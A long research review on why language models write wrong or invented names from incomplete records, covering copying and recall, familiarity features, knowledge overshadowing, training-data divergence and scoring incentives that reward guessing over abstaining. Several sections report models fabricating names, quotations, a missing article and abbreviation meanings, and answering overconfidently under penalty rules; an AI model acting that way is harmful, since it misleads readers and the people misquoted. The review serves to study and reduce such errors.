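Attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier in the text, can copy a token from the prompt by raising its score. Recall raises the scores of tokens that training has associated with the context, such as the names of Houston players. The contributions from copying and recall roughly add up, so a large one can outweigh a small one.

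Some made-up scores show why it matters when a log gives only an initial. Suppose the model is choosing between "Cam" and "Christian", and recall gives "Christian" a one-point lead because the training data contained more about Christian Wood. If the log has "Cam Whitmore", copying might add five points to "Cam", which then leads by four and has a probability of 98%. If the log has only "C. Whitmore", the initial adds the same amount to both names, so "Christian" keeps its one-point lead and has a probability of 73%.

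The model chooses the surname separately. Copying still raises the score of "Whitmore", which is in the log, but the text now ends in "Christian", so recall raises the score of "Wood". If recall is again ahead by one point, "Wood" also has a probability of 73%. Sampling from these probabilities would produce "Christian Wood" about 53% of the time. At temperature zero, the setting in the basketball experiment, the model would write it every time, however narrow the lead. Nobody has measured the real scores behind the Wood sentence, so this explanation is possible but not established.

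Older research supports the second step. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, studied three networks trained on Wikipedia articles. Only 2% to 3% of the pairs of adjacent words in the generated text occurred in neither the training data nor the preceding text, compared with 6% in text written by people. A first name and surname form such a pair. "Christian Wood" is common in basketball coverage and "Christian Whitmore" is not, so a model that rarely produces new pairs would tend to complete "Christian" with "Wood".

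McCoy and colleagues did not count names separately, so applying their finding to names is an inference. It would help to explain why the wrong names in the basketball paper, such as Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood, belong to real players instead of combining a correct surname with a wrong first name. The pattern does not always hold, since "Linda Rajahuhta" and "Yair Leviathan" are new combinations. Both surnames are rare enough that a model may have had no familiar full name to produce instead.

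### How a model registers that a name is familiar

Chat models sometimes decline to answer questions about people they know nothing about, so something inside them must distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

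They then used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active "features" out of a very large set. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. For each one, the researchers calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and did the reverse to find features for unknown names. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group, whether the name was a player's or a song's. "LeBron James" activated the feature for known names, and the made-up player "Wilson Brown" activated the one for unknown names. So did "Michael Joordan", which differs from a very famous name by one letter.

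These features affect what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer nearly every time, and it also declined a question about a well-known player. When they removed the model's ability to produce that feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

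The features also changed how the model used a name. Certain attention heads collect the facts associated with a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement in its model Claude in 2025. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default, and signals for known entities overrode that default, sometimes wrongly. Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, whom the researchers had made up, but began to hallucinate once they injected signals of familiarity. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's paper on this work, suggests that even without any injected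 signals, a name such as Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal when the model lacks the facts to answer.

Familiarity with a name is different from knowledge about the person or organisation it belongs to, and a half-familiar name may be riskier than a completely unknown one. A regional politician who appears a few times in the training data could have a half-familiar name.

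All these experiments give the model a name and ask for a fact, whereas an incomplete record often supplies the facts without the name. Two extensions to such records seem reasonable, but both are inferences. If one extra letter can make "Michael Jordan" look unknown, an initial may also prevent a model from recognising a player it has learned a good deal about. A model that does classify a name as unfamiliar may also have no convenient way to act on that. It can begin a reply to a question with "I don't have information", but halfway through a sentence in a match report, the next token has to continue the sentence.

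Ferrando and colleagues also found signs that a model can have information about its own uncertainty without using it. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, they measured one feature just before each answer began, using only questions the model went on to answer. Given a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, the feature's value distinguished them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a patient's condition. Asking a model directly whether it knows something may not help much. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

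### The pull of famous names

Models recall some names more readily than others. The clearest and oldest evidence involving partial names comes from *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020), which gave language models a first name and recorded the most probable next word. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, with the first name alone and at the end of two different openings.

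| First name | Alone | "A new report from CNN says that …" | "A newly published biography of …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 71% | Trump, 99% | Trump, 93% |
| Marco | Rubio, 15% | Rubio, 98% | Polo, 68% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 11% | Netanyahu, 79% | Franklin, 61% |
| Elizabeth | a comma, 5% | Warren, 90% | Taylor, 17% |

Even when the sentence introduced "my best friend, Donald", the next word was "Trump" with a probability of 34%. The context usually determines which famous person the model selects, as the two Marcos show, but it rarely prevents the model from selecting one. Training data also affects how often a model adds a famous surname. Without other context, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, added the famous surname to 51% of the first names of people in the news. An earlier model trained mainly on fiction added it to none of them.

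Present-day models are much better at using context, and these prompts contained no surname to copy. The results still show what recall contributes when the cue is weak. By inference, "C." in a report about Houston is the same kind of cue, although a surname follows it in the log.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general explanation. It describes *knowledge overshadowing*, in which one condition in a prompt dominates another and the model combines facts that do not belong together. This happens even if every statement in the training data is true. The error rate rises with the imbalance between the common condition and the rare one, and with the length of the common condition's description. The researchers also used signs of overshadowing to predict errors before the model made them, with an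 F1 of up to 82%.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) sets out the situation formally. Two facts have a shared part and a distinguishing part:

- common fact: shared part + distinguishing part A → answer A
- rare fact: shared part + distinguishing part B → answer B

If a model has seen one fact much more often than a similar one, it tends to give the answer from the more common fact even when the prompt is about the other. This is more likely when the part of the prompt that distinguishes the two facts is short, because it carries less information than the longer text around it.

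This can also be applied to abbreviated names, though neither paper tests them. In a basketball log, thousands of plays share the same team, kind of shot and layout, and only the player's name distinguishes them. Changing "Dalton Knecht" to "D. Knecht" shortens the distinguishing part. A party code is a more extreme case, since "LP" has to outweigh everything the model associates with elections.

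Famous subjects can also displace correct ones when the prompt states the requirements in full. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, asked models questions with several conditions and found that they tended to give famous answers even when these were wrong. Asked for three explorers from Spain who had sailed around the world, GPT-4o named Ferdinand Magellan and added that he was born in Portugal. Magellan also fails the second condition, because he died in the Philippines before the voyage ended, but the paper notes only the first failure. The remark about Portugal suggests that the model had the relevant fact but did not use it to exclude him. Hao and colleagues base their finding on reading the outputs and do not give a rate.

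Ambiguous names cause a related problem. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested names that can refer to more than one kind of thing. On average, models chose the right reading 85% of the time, but as little as 75% when the prompt left the reading open. They were biased towards preferred readings and did not always apply knowledge they had.

A well-known name may change how a model treats the rest of its data. A LessWrong post, *entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, describes experiments that gave Llama 3.1 laboratory results for a patient called Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary. When asked for public health measures, the model put isolation or quarantine first whatever the results were. The author calls this part of the work exploratory, but it resembles the case of the councillor called Michael Jordan, in which the name is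 correct but the model credits him with NBA titles.

Fame is therefore a plausible reason why the models in the basketball study credited LeBron James with Dalton Knecht's baskets. Sundararajan and colleagues quote a sentence describing "a series of baskets from LeBron James and Anthony Davis", when the scorers were Knecht and Davis. There are at least two other explanations. James is likely to appear in many more plays than Knecht, so the model could have copied his name from the wrong part of the log. The training data must also contain the phrase "LeBron James and Anthony Davis" many times, because the two were the team's main stars for years, and Davis's name was correct here. Swapping James's and Knecht's names throughout the log would help to separate these explanations. If the summary still gave James too much credit, his fame would be the more likely cause. If it favoured Knecht instead,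 the more likely cause would be the number of mentions in the log.

### Names that appear when none is supplied

When the prompt contains no part of a name, a model may still write one. The best evidence on which names it then writes comes from fiction, where inventing names is part of the task. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined 20,000 stories by mostly small language models. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. After discarding incoherent words, the researchers found only 71 different names in the whole collection. The most frequent names differed between models, but nearly all 71 appeared in every model's output.

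Models can also leave people unnamed when the kind of text allows it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) extracted 88,919 characters from 44,782 stories by 20 models, and 31% of the characters had no name or only a role, such as "the keeper". Similarly, the patient summaries described earlier referred to "your doctor". News reports leave less room for this, because readers expect a quotation to have a named speaker.

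The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in June 2026 that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. Their names were given as Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. According to the full article, reprinted by Techdirt, after EFF tried to contact the site, it published a story quoting "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director, who does not exist either.

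By the definitions used here, these would be invented names, though the last one is less clear. A real Jared Cohen founded Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, and the surname is one letter away from that of Cindy Cohn, EFF's long-time executive director. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model recalled Cohen as a familiar name in technology policy, garbled Cohn, or put together two common names.

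The site probably used a language model to produce the articles, but this is unproven because it did not explain its method. "Sarah Chen" looks like a default name for an expert in a news story, as "Elias" is for a lighthouse keeper. This is an inference, since the fiction studies did not count names in news reports. If it is right, the default depends on the genre and the person's supposed job, and a model that fills the same blank field in hundreds of records may write the same few names repeatedly.

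Generated text can also attribute invented quotations to real people. In an earlier article, EFF described a story on the site WebProNews that quoted Eva Galperin, an EFF staff member, about a data breach. She had never given anyone the quotation.

Models can invent much more than a name when input is missing. Hao and colleagues asked seven models to compare or summarise three articles but left one out. A good reply would have pointed out the missing article. Depending on the model and task, only 4% to 22% of replies earned a perfect score. Some models made up the article without comment, while others said they were using a hypothetical one. The test used models from 2024, and replies could lose marks for other reasons, so these figures do not measure how often current models overlook missing data.

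### Complete records containing false facts

In their experiment on Czech and Slovak subjects, Kochelka and colleagues found that models almost never "correct" a record that contradicts what they have learned, which suggests that recall is less powerful than these examples imply. The researchers prepared each set of one to nine facts in three versions: a true one, one in which they randomly replaced people, places, dates and other items with real ones of the same type, and one in which the replacements were fictional. The nine models turned each set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

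Another language model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to its facts on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told which version it was reading:

| Models | True facts | Fictional facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Altering the facts lowered the average by 0.049, about 1% of the scale. Model size made far more difference, mainly because the small models could hardly write Upper Sorbian. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative changed the average by only 0.012.

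The highest rate of wrong entities given earlier, 4.7% for the small models, is for facts that these models had labelled as fictional in a separate test. About four-fifths of the outputs behind this rate came from one model, Tiny Aya, which labelled most of its inputs as fictional. The rate may therefore reflect Tiny Aya's weaknesses more than any effect of fictional names.

#### How the choice of judge changed the result

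The researchers had first planned to use DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge and adjusted its instructions until its ratings came closer to those of human annotators. They then compared it with other models and switched to Kimi K3. The two judges rated exactly the same texts:

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human ratings on 108 new texts (weighted kappa) | 0.711 | 0.350 |
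| Loss of faithfulness when facts were altered | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Large models adding unsupported information to facts they took to be true | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| The same, for facts they took to be altered | 0.7% | 10.7% |

Using DeepSeek's ratings alone, the researchers would have found a loss more than three times as large, and might have concluded that large models embellish a record much more often when they disbelieve it. With Kimi K3's ratings, that difference almost disappears. DeepSeek had looked respectable on the 540 texts used for the adjustments, with 81% of its ratings within one point of the human rating. An overall figure like this can hide a bias that affects one version of the data more than another.

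Kimi K3 was biased too. On the 648 texts with human ratings, it scored higher than the annotators by 0.35 points when the facts were true but by only 0.16 when they were altered. The difference, 0.19, is about four times the drop in faithfulness it was supposed to measure. The researchers had chosen these texts to include many difficult cases, so one cannot simply subtract the bias from the main result. But the bias is large enough that altering the facts may not have reduced faithfulness at all.

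#### What the result means for incomplete records

The experiment is good evidence that recall does not routinely override a name in the prompt. The altered versions replaced people with other people, so a model that relied on memory could have restored the right name, but this seldom happened. In terms of the made-up scores above, copying a complete name seems to score well above recall.

But every record was complete, so the models always had something to copy and never had to expand an initial or choose between guessing a name and leaving it out. The results are therefore little evidence of how often a model fills a blank, and they are compatible with the view that recall matters most when there is nothing definite to copy. Replacing the first names in the same facts with initials would be a simple way to find out.

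The researchers also deliberately chose obscure subjects, because they wanted local knowledge that models would only partly have learned. The small models identified the true, altered and fictional sets about as well as random guessing would, and a model that has not learned the true fact cannot restore it. This objection is weaker for the large models, which identified slightly more than half the sets correctly and were almost equally faithful to facts they classified as true and facts they classified as altered. But a model can classify an obscure fact as false without having a famous alternative to put in its place.

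Some of the conflicts that did surface involved well-known subjects. Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and told to preserve every date exactly, but it wrote 1620, the true date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. Both cases involve dates rather than names, but they show that recall can displace a value even when the prompt gives it in full. Llama 4 Scout's average score was 4.82 for facts it took to be true and 4.68 for those it took to be altered, a larger gap than the large models showed.

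Input length is another reason for caution. Average faithfulness across all nine models fell from 4.53 for a single fact to 4.36 for sets of four to nine, although gpt-oss-120b, the most faithful model, showed no decline. A basketball log has more than 450 plays, and the model must select a few and combine others. Copying a name correctly from a list of nine facts is much easier than finding the right name among hundreds of similar lines.

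## How training encourages filling gaps

A model that recalls a likely name could still keep the initial given in the data or leave the person out, but two features of training make this less likely. Many of the texts that data-to-text systems learned from contain names that are missing from the paired data, and the tests developers use to compare models usually give no credit for admitting that something is missing.

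### Texts that contain more than their data

Source-reference divergence occurs when the human-written text in a training pair, called the reference, contains information missing from the data. One reference in WikiBio describes Michael Dahlquist as "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but his infobox does not mention the band. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the reference, given the infobox. This pair therefore makes the model more likely to name a band whenever it describes a drummer, even if the infobox lists none.

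Such pairs were the majority in WikiBio. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers judge each reference and found that 62% contained information one could not infer from the table. This figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what counts as a reasonable inference (kappa 0.30), and it covers dates and nationalities as well as names.

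Wang (2020) reports in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that about 40% of the content of RotoWire's summaries has no basis in the statistical tables. Among the unsupported sentences Wang classified in 30 summaries, the largest group, 44%, concerned past games, such as a player's recent average, and another 21% concerned the schedule, typically the next opponent. A network trained on these summaries learns to end a report by naming an opponent, even if its data do not include the fixture. This probably explains the wrong opponents that Thomson and Reiter found in the output of three such networks.

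The usual automatic score made matters worse. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with the reference, and it ignores the table. Dhingra and colleagues proposed a replacement, PARENT, which checks the text against both. They compared the two on three made-up descriptions of Dahlquist, which differ only in how they continue after "was a drummer":

| Continuation | Supported by the table? | BLEU | PARENT |
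|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| None | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives the highest score to the sentence with an imported name because "in the" and "band" match the reference, even though it names the wrong band. A developer who picks the model with the best BLEU score could therefore choose the one that guesses most.

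### The Naver Labs system

A system from the research laboratory Naver Labs Europe shows how learning from such texts can both help and harm. Saleh, Bérard and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the Document-Level Generation and Translation Task*. They trained a network to translate documents, then trained it further on RotoWire, and the resulting system came first in a 2019 competition. The input for each game gave the date, the teams and their next fixtures, the scores and the best players' statistics.

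The network also wrote names that were nowhere in this input. It correctly placed a Golden State Warriors home game at Oracle Arena, called the Philadelphia team the Sixers, and used a player's nickname, "the Greek Freak". A reader would welcome these additions, but the network added injuries in the same way, reporting that Ricky Rubio (knee) and Karl-Anthony Towns (ankle) were out of a game although the data contained no injury news. A network can memorise a team's home stadium because it seldom changes, but injuries change from week to week, so the network can only imitate sentences that report them.

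When Saleh and colleagues replaced a team's name in the data with a fictional one, the Naver network "almost always" wrote the name of an existing team instead, even though the record was complete. Kochelka and colleagues found that recent models rarely do this. The difference is understandable, since the Naver network had specialised in about 3,400 reports on the same few teams.

Saleh and colleagues suspected that the network had trained too long on too little data. Versions saved earlier in training seemed to handle unfamiliar team names better but had lower BLEU scores, and the researchers chose their final version by BLEU. The test data also favoured memorisation, because 222 of RotoWire's 728 test games were also in its training set, with different but similar stories. The researchers thought adding the missing facts to the data would prevent most of the hallucinations.

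### Removing or labelling unsupported text

If extra names in the references cause the problem, one remedy is to discard those references. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, did this for news summaries and found that filtering alone reduced hallucinated entities. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) also found that models trained on filtered data always had a higher share of entities that were in the source. In one example from that paper, a summary of an article about Americans stranded in Yemen named Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent whom the article did not mention. The model had probably learned the name from other training articles about Yemen.

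Filtering can remove most of the training data and lower a model's score. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) found about 150,000 training examples whose summaries contained an entity missing from the article and only 50,000 whose summaries did not. The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of the two groups, keeping the total number of examples fixed. Models trained on more examples from the first group wrote fewer factual entities but scored higher on ROUGE, another measure of overlap with the reference.

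Wang deleted the unsupported sentences from the RotoWire summaries, which cut their average length from 334 words to 206. Training on the shorter summaries raised the share of extracted claims that agreed with the data from 74.8% to 79.9% for one model and from 87.5% to 91.5% for another. These claims pair a player or team with a number, so the improvement does not show whether the models also stopped naming unknown opponents.

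Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept every WikiBio example but divided them into five equal groups by how much of their text the table did not support. She put a tag for the group in front of each table. After training, she always supplied the tag for the group with the least unsupported text. The network could still learn grammar and vocabulary from the other examples, while associating their unsupported facts with other tags.

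She estimated the divergence in two ways. One was the share of the reference's words that are missing from the table:

divergence = 1 − (words in both reference and table) / (words in reference)

For example, the WikiBio reference for the cyclist Kian Emadi reads "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". Of its 11 words, only "kian", "emadi" and "track" are in his table, so the divergence is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. This is too high, because it counts "is", "a" and "cyclist" as unsupported. The other method compares two networks, one given the table and one trained only on the texts. If the network with the table fails to predict a word in the reference and gives it a lower probability than the other network does, the table probably does not support that word.

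Human raters judged sentences generated from 200 tables:

| Training | Faithful sentences | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells mentioned, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags based on shared words | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags based on the two networks | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The tags based on two networks made the sentences more faithful without making them less informative. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data worked less well. It hardly changed the network's precision but reduced the share of relevant information it reported, as measured by PARENT, from 42.0% to 37.7%.

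One tag for a whole example is still crude. In the sentence about Emadi, the table supports his name and sport but not his birth date or nationality. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, therefore labelled individual words. A word counts as supported if it is in the table or often occurs with something in the table across the whole dataset. The method then averages the scores within each short statement, so every word in "29 july 1992" gets the same score.

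Rebuffel and colleagues' network has three parallel parts, for content, hallucination and fluency. When it trains on a supported word, the content and fluency parts each have a weight of 0.5. When the word is unsupported, the hallucination part replaces the content part. After training, the user can set the hallucination part's weight to zero. Rebuffel and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on WikiBio with no loss of fluency. They also trained the network on the original Wikipedia sentences in ToTTo and tested it on the versions that annotators had cleaned, to show that it could cope with very noisy data.

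None of these studies covered initials, where it is less clear what to remove. A filter that requires an exact match would discard every reference that has "Cam Whitmore" when the log has "C. Whitmore". A filter that matches surnames would keep them all and teach the model to expand initials. Rebuffel and colleagues' method might also count "Cam" as supported if it often appears with "C. Whitmore" in the training pairs.

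### What carries over to prompted models

These remedies apply to people who train a model, and most of the tests used networks trained on a single dataset. Someone who gives a table to a general-purpose model cannot filter its training text. That text includes many match reports and biographies with full names, but seldom alongside the data behind them, so the model learns the style of such reports more than a habit of adding to a table. Filippova's tag worked because the network had seen it on thousands of relatively clean examples, so it also differs from an instruction to use only the data provided.

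Divergence between records and reports directly matters again when a company trains an existing model further on its own data. If the company's reporters added names from their notes, the model will learn to add names without having the notes. This may have happened with LLaDA. In a small manual check by Merimi and colleagues, the version trained further on ToTTo substituted entities more often than the original did. If the training inputs lacked page titles, as the test inputs did, the model was trained to write names missing from its input. The difference could also be due to chance.

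### Facts that training data contain only once

Clean references would not remove the tendency to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can be expected to produce falsehoods after its initial training even if all the training text is true. They start from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones in a list will also write false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the list.

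Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from other examples. A birthday does not, so a model either has seen it or has to guess. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a simple approximate rule:

share of wrong answers ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It may have memorised the ones that appear once and get others wrong, but the number that appear once can be used to estimate how many are missing from the data. For example, if 1,000 mentions of local councillors include 200 councillors who are mentioned only once, the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is about 200 in 1,000, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

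First names are largely arbitrary too. Nothing about the surname Smith or a seat on a council determines whether "J." stands for Joan or James. The rule therefore suggests why models should do worse with councillors than with NBA stars, whose full names appear in the training data thousands of times. But it does not give an error rate for initials, as the full version of the result makes clear:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

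Here, s is the share of facts seen once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/m is about 0.005. An initial leaves far fewer wrong answers. If there are 20 wrong first names, 2/m is 0.10, and a minimum error rate of 20% falls to 10% before the other deductions. A rare initial such as Q could reduce the minimum to zero. The proof also assumes that all answers are equally likely, but a guess of "John" for "J." will be right more often than a guess of "Jabez".

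The result applies only to a model that has had only its initial training, when its probabilities tend to match real frequencies. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or the option of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that a program can avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying that it does not know.

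Errors also have causes other than rare facts. Most publications appear several times, on web pages and in other papers' references, so few should be facts that a model sees only once in training. Yet models are notorious for producing false references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles and authors than a database.

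### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Developers train models further after this initial stage, partly to reduce hallucinations. This training could teach models to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

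A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A first name that is 30% likely to be right would then score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, while leaving the initial alone scores 0. The table adds two guesses from the earlier example of the council archive. "Joan Smith" is right for 50% of the votes recorded under "J. Smith", and a guess that also uses the party column is right for 80%.

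| Confidence required (t) | Penalty | Guess 30% likely to be right | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

A newspaper that would have to print a correction might reasonably want a threshold of 0.9 or more, which would rule out even the 80% guess.

Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4 and a fair one with hallucinations 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticises four other popular tests for the same reason, but distinguishes between formats. In a multiple-choice test, even a random guess can raise the score. When the model has to write its own answer, a guess helps only if the model has some clue, such as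 an initial and a team name.

Training can also reward guessing directly. Developers often train a model to produce replies that human annotators prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. An annotator who can't see the log would probably prefer "Christian Wood" to "C. Whitmore", because a full name reads better and looks no less reliable.

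This training leads chatbots to guess what unexplained abbreviations mean. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without giving any context. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, whose supposed name did not match the letters. None asked where the abbreviation came from. Asking would have been sensible, as it would be for an unexplained "LP" in an election table.

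### Training models to abstain

If rewards encourage guessing, different rewards should reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tests this by rewarding models for answering "I don't know" as well as for answering correctly. A moderate reward for abstention significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If that reward is too large, training gives the model little incentive to answer at all. Showing models examples of abstention beforehand could also help them recognise when to abstain, if done carefully.

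Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different scoring rules, but they did compare two existing OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
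| GPT-5-mini | Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models see only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many mistakes. When the instructions call for a guess, GPT-5-mini answers almost every question and is slightly more accurate than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini could therefore have guessed without those instructions, but it mostly did not.

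### Objections to the incentive explanation

GPT-5-mini is also hard for the theory to explain, because it left most of the questions unanswered even though the popular tests would give it no credit for doing so. OpenAI's rules for its models, which Kalai and colleagues cite, rank no answer above a wrong one. Test scores are evidently one influence among several, and a laboratory can choose to resist them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when the 2025 paper appeared, and a reader may feel that it places too much responsibility on public leaderboards and too little on the companies that train the models. The experiments with abstention rewards support the more modest claim that rewards affect how often a model guesses, but they do not show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from pursuing high scores.

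Writing from a record also differs from taking a test. The scoring example treats a reply as right, wrong or absent, but a writer who keeps "J. Smith" still tells the reader something useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a doubtful detail is one of many ways to express uncertainty, and that their categories are incomplete. They also exclude errors that depend on information outside the prompt. Confusing the two Thunder players who both appear as "J. Williams" would be such an error.

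Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt may be of limited help. Users rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers, and models do not always follow such instructions. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule attached. All four abstained more often as the penalty rose. But at the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, each was so overconfident in its guesses that its average score was negative, and it would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. Newer models have since replaced all four.

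### What OpenAI's figures show about missing input

In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the first paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 still hallucinated, but significantly less than its predecessors. These results concern questions that a model answers from memory, where it may lack the knowledge it needs. In an incomplete record, part of the input is missing, and a model could detect an empty name field without knowing anything about the person.

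The closest evidence on that is the *PhantomFill* test, in which GPT-5.5 reported that a customer quotation was missing, but the test came from outside researchers and did not involve names. A match report is harder still because it has no separate field for reporting a gap. A change of instructions cut GPT-5-mini's rate of unanswered questions from 63.2% to 1.5%, so a low hallucination rate on direct questions is a poor guide to what a model will do with "C. Whitmore" when asked for 450 words in the style of a professional reporter.

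## Mitigations during and after generation

A newspaper that uses a commercial model can change what goes into the prompt, limit what the model may write, and check the text before publication, but it cannot change how the developer trained the model. Repairing tables reduced errors of every kind, whereas most of the methods below deal more directly with names. Few tests of these methods counted wrong names separately, so their effect on names is often inferred.

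### Looking up abbreviated names first

The simplest remedy for "C. Whitmore" is to replace it with the player's full name before the record goes to the model. A program takes the surname, initial and team from the record and looks for matching players in the squad list for that date. If it finds one, it writes the full name into the record. If it finds two, as it would for "J. Williams" of Oklahoma City, it should keep the initial or ask a person. If it finds none, either the record or the squad list probably contains a mistake.

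Identifiers are safer than names. *Towards Comprehensive Basketball Understanding* (2026) describes a workflow for writing play-by-play logs from video. The workflow identifies each player by team and jersey number, and matches these identities to events using only the tracking number that software assigns to each person on the court. Jersey numbers are unique within a team, so they distinguish team-mates who share a surname and an initial.

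Approximate matching is riskier. A common method picks the listed name with the smallest edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace. "J. Williams" is four edits from "Jalen Williams" and five from "Jaylin Williams". This method would always choose Jalen over Jaylin, only because his name is one letter shorter.

No study appears to have measured how many wrong names a squad list prevents. In the Aberdeen basketball experiment, the formats with full names probably led to fewer name errors than the raw log, but they also separated the fields, so the full names alone may not explain the difference.

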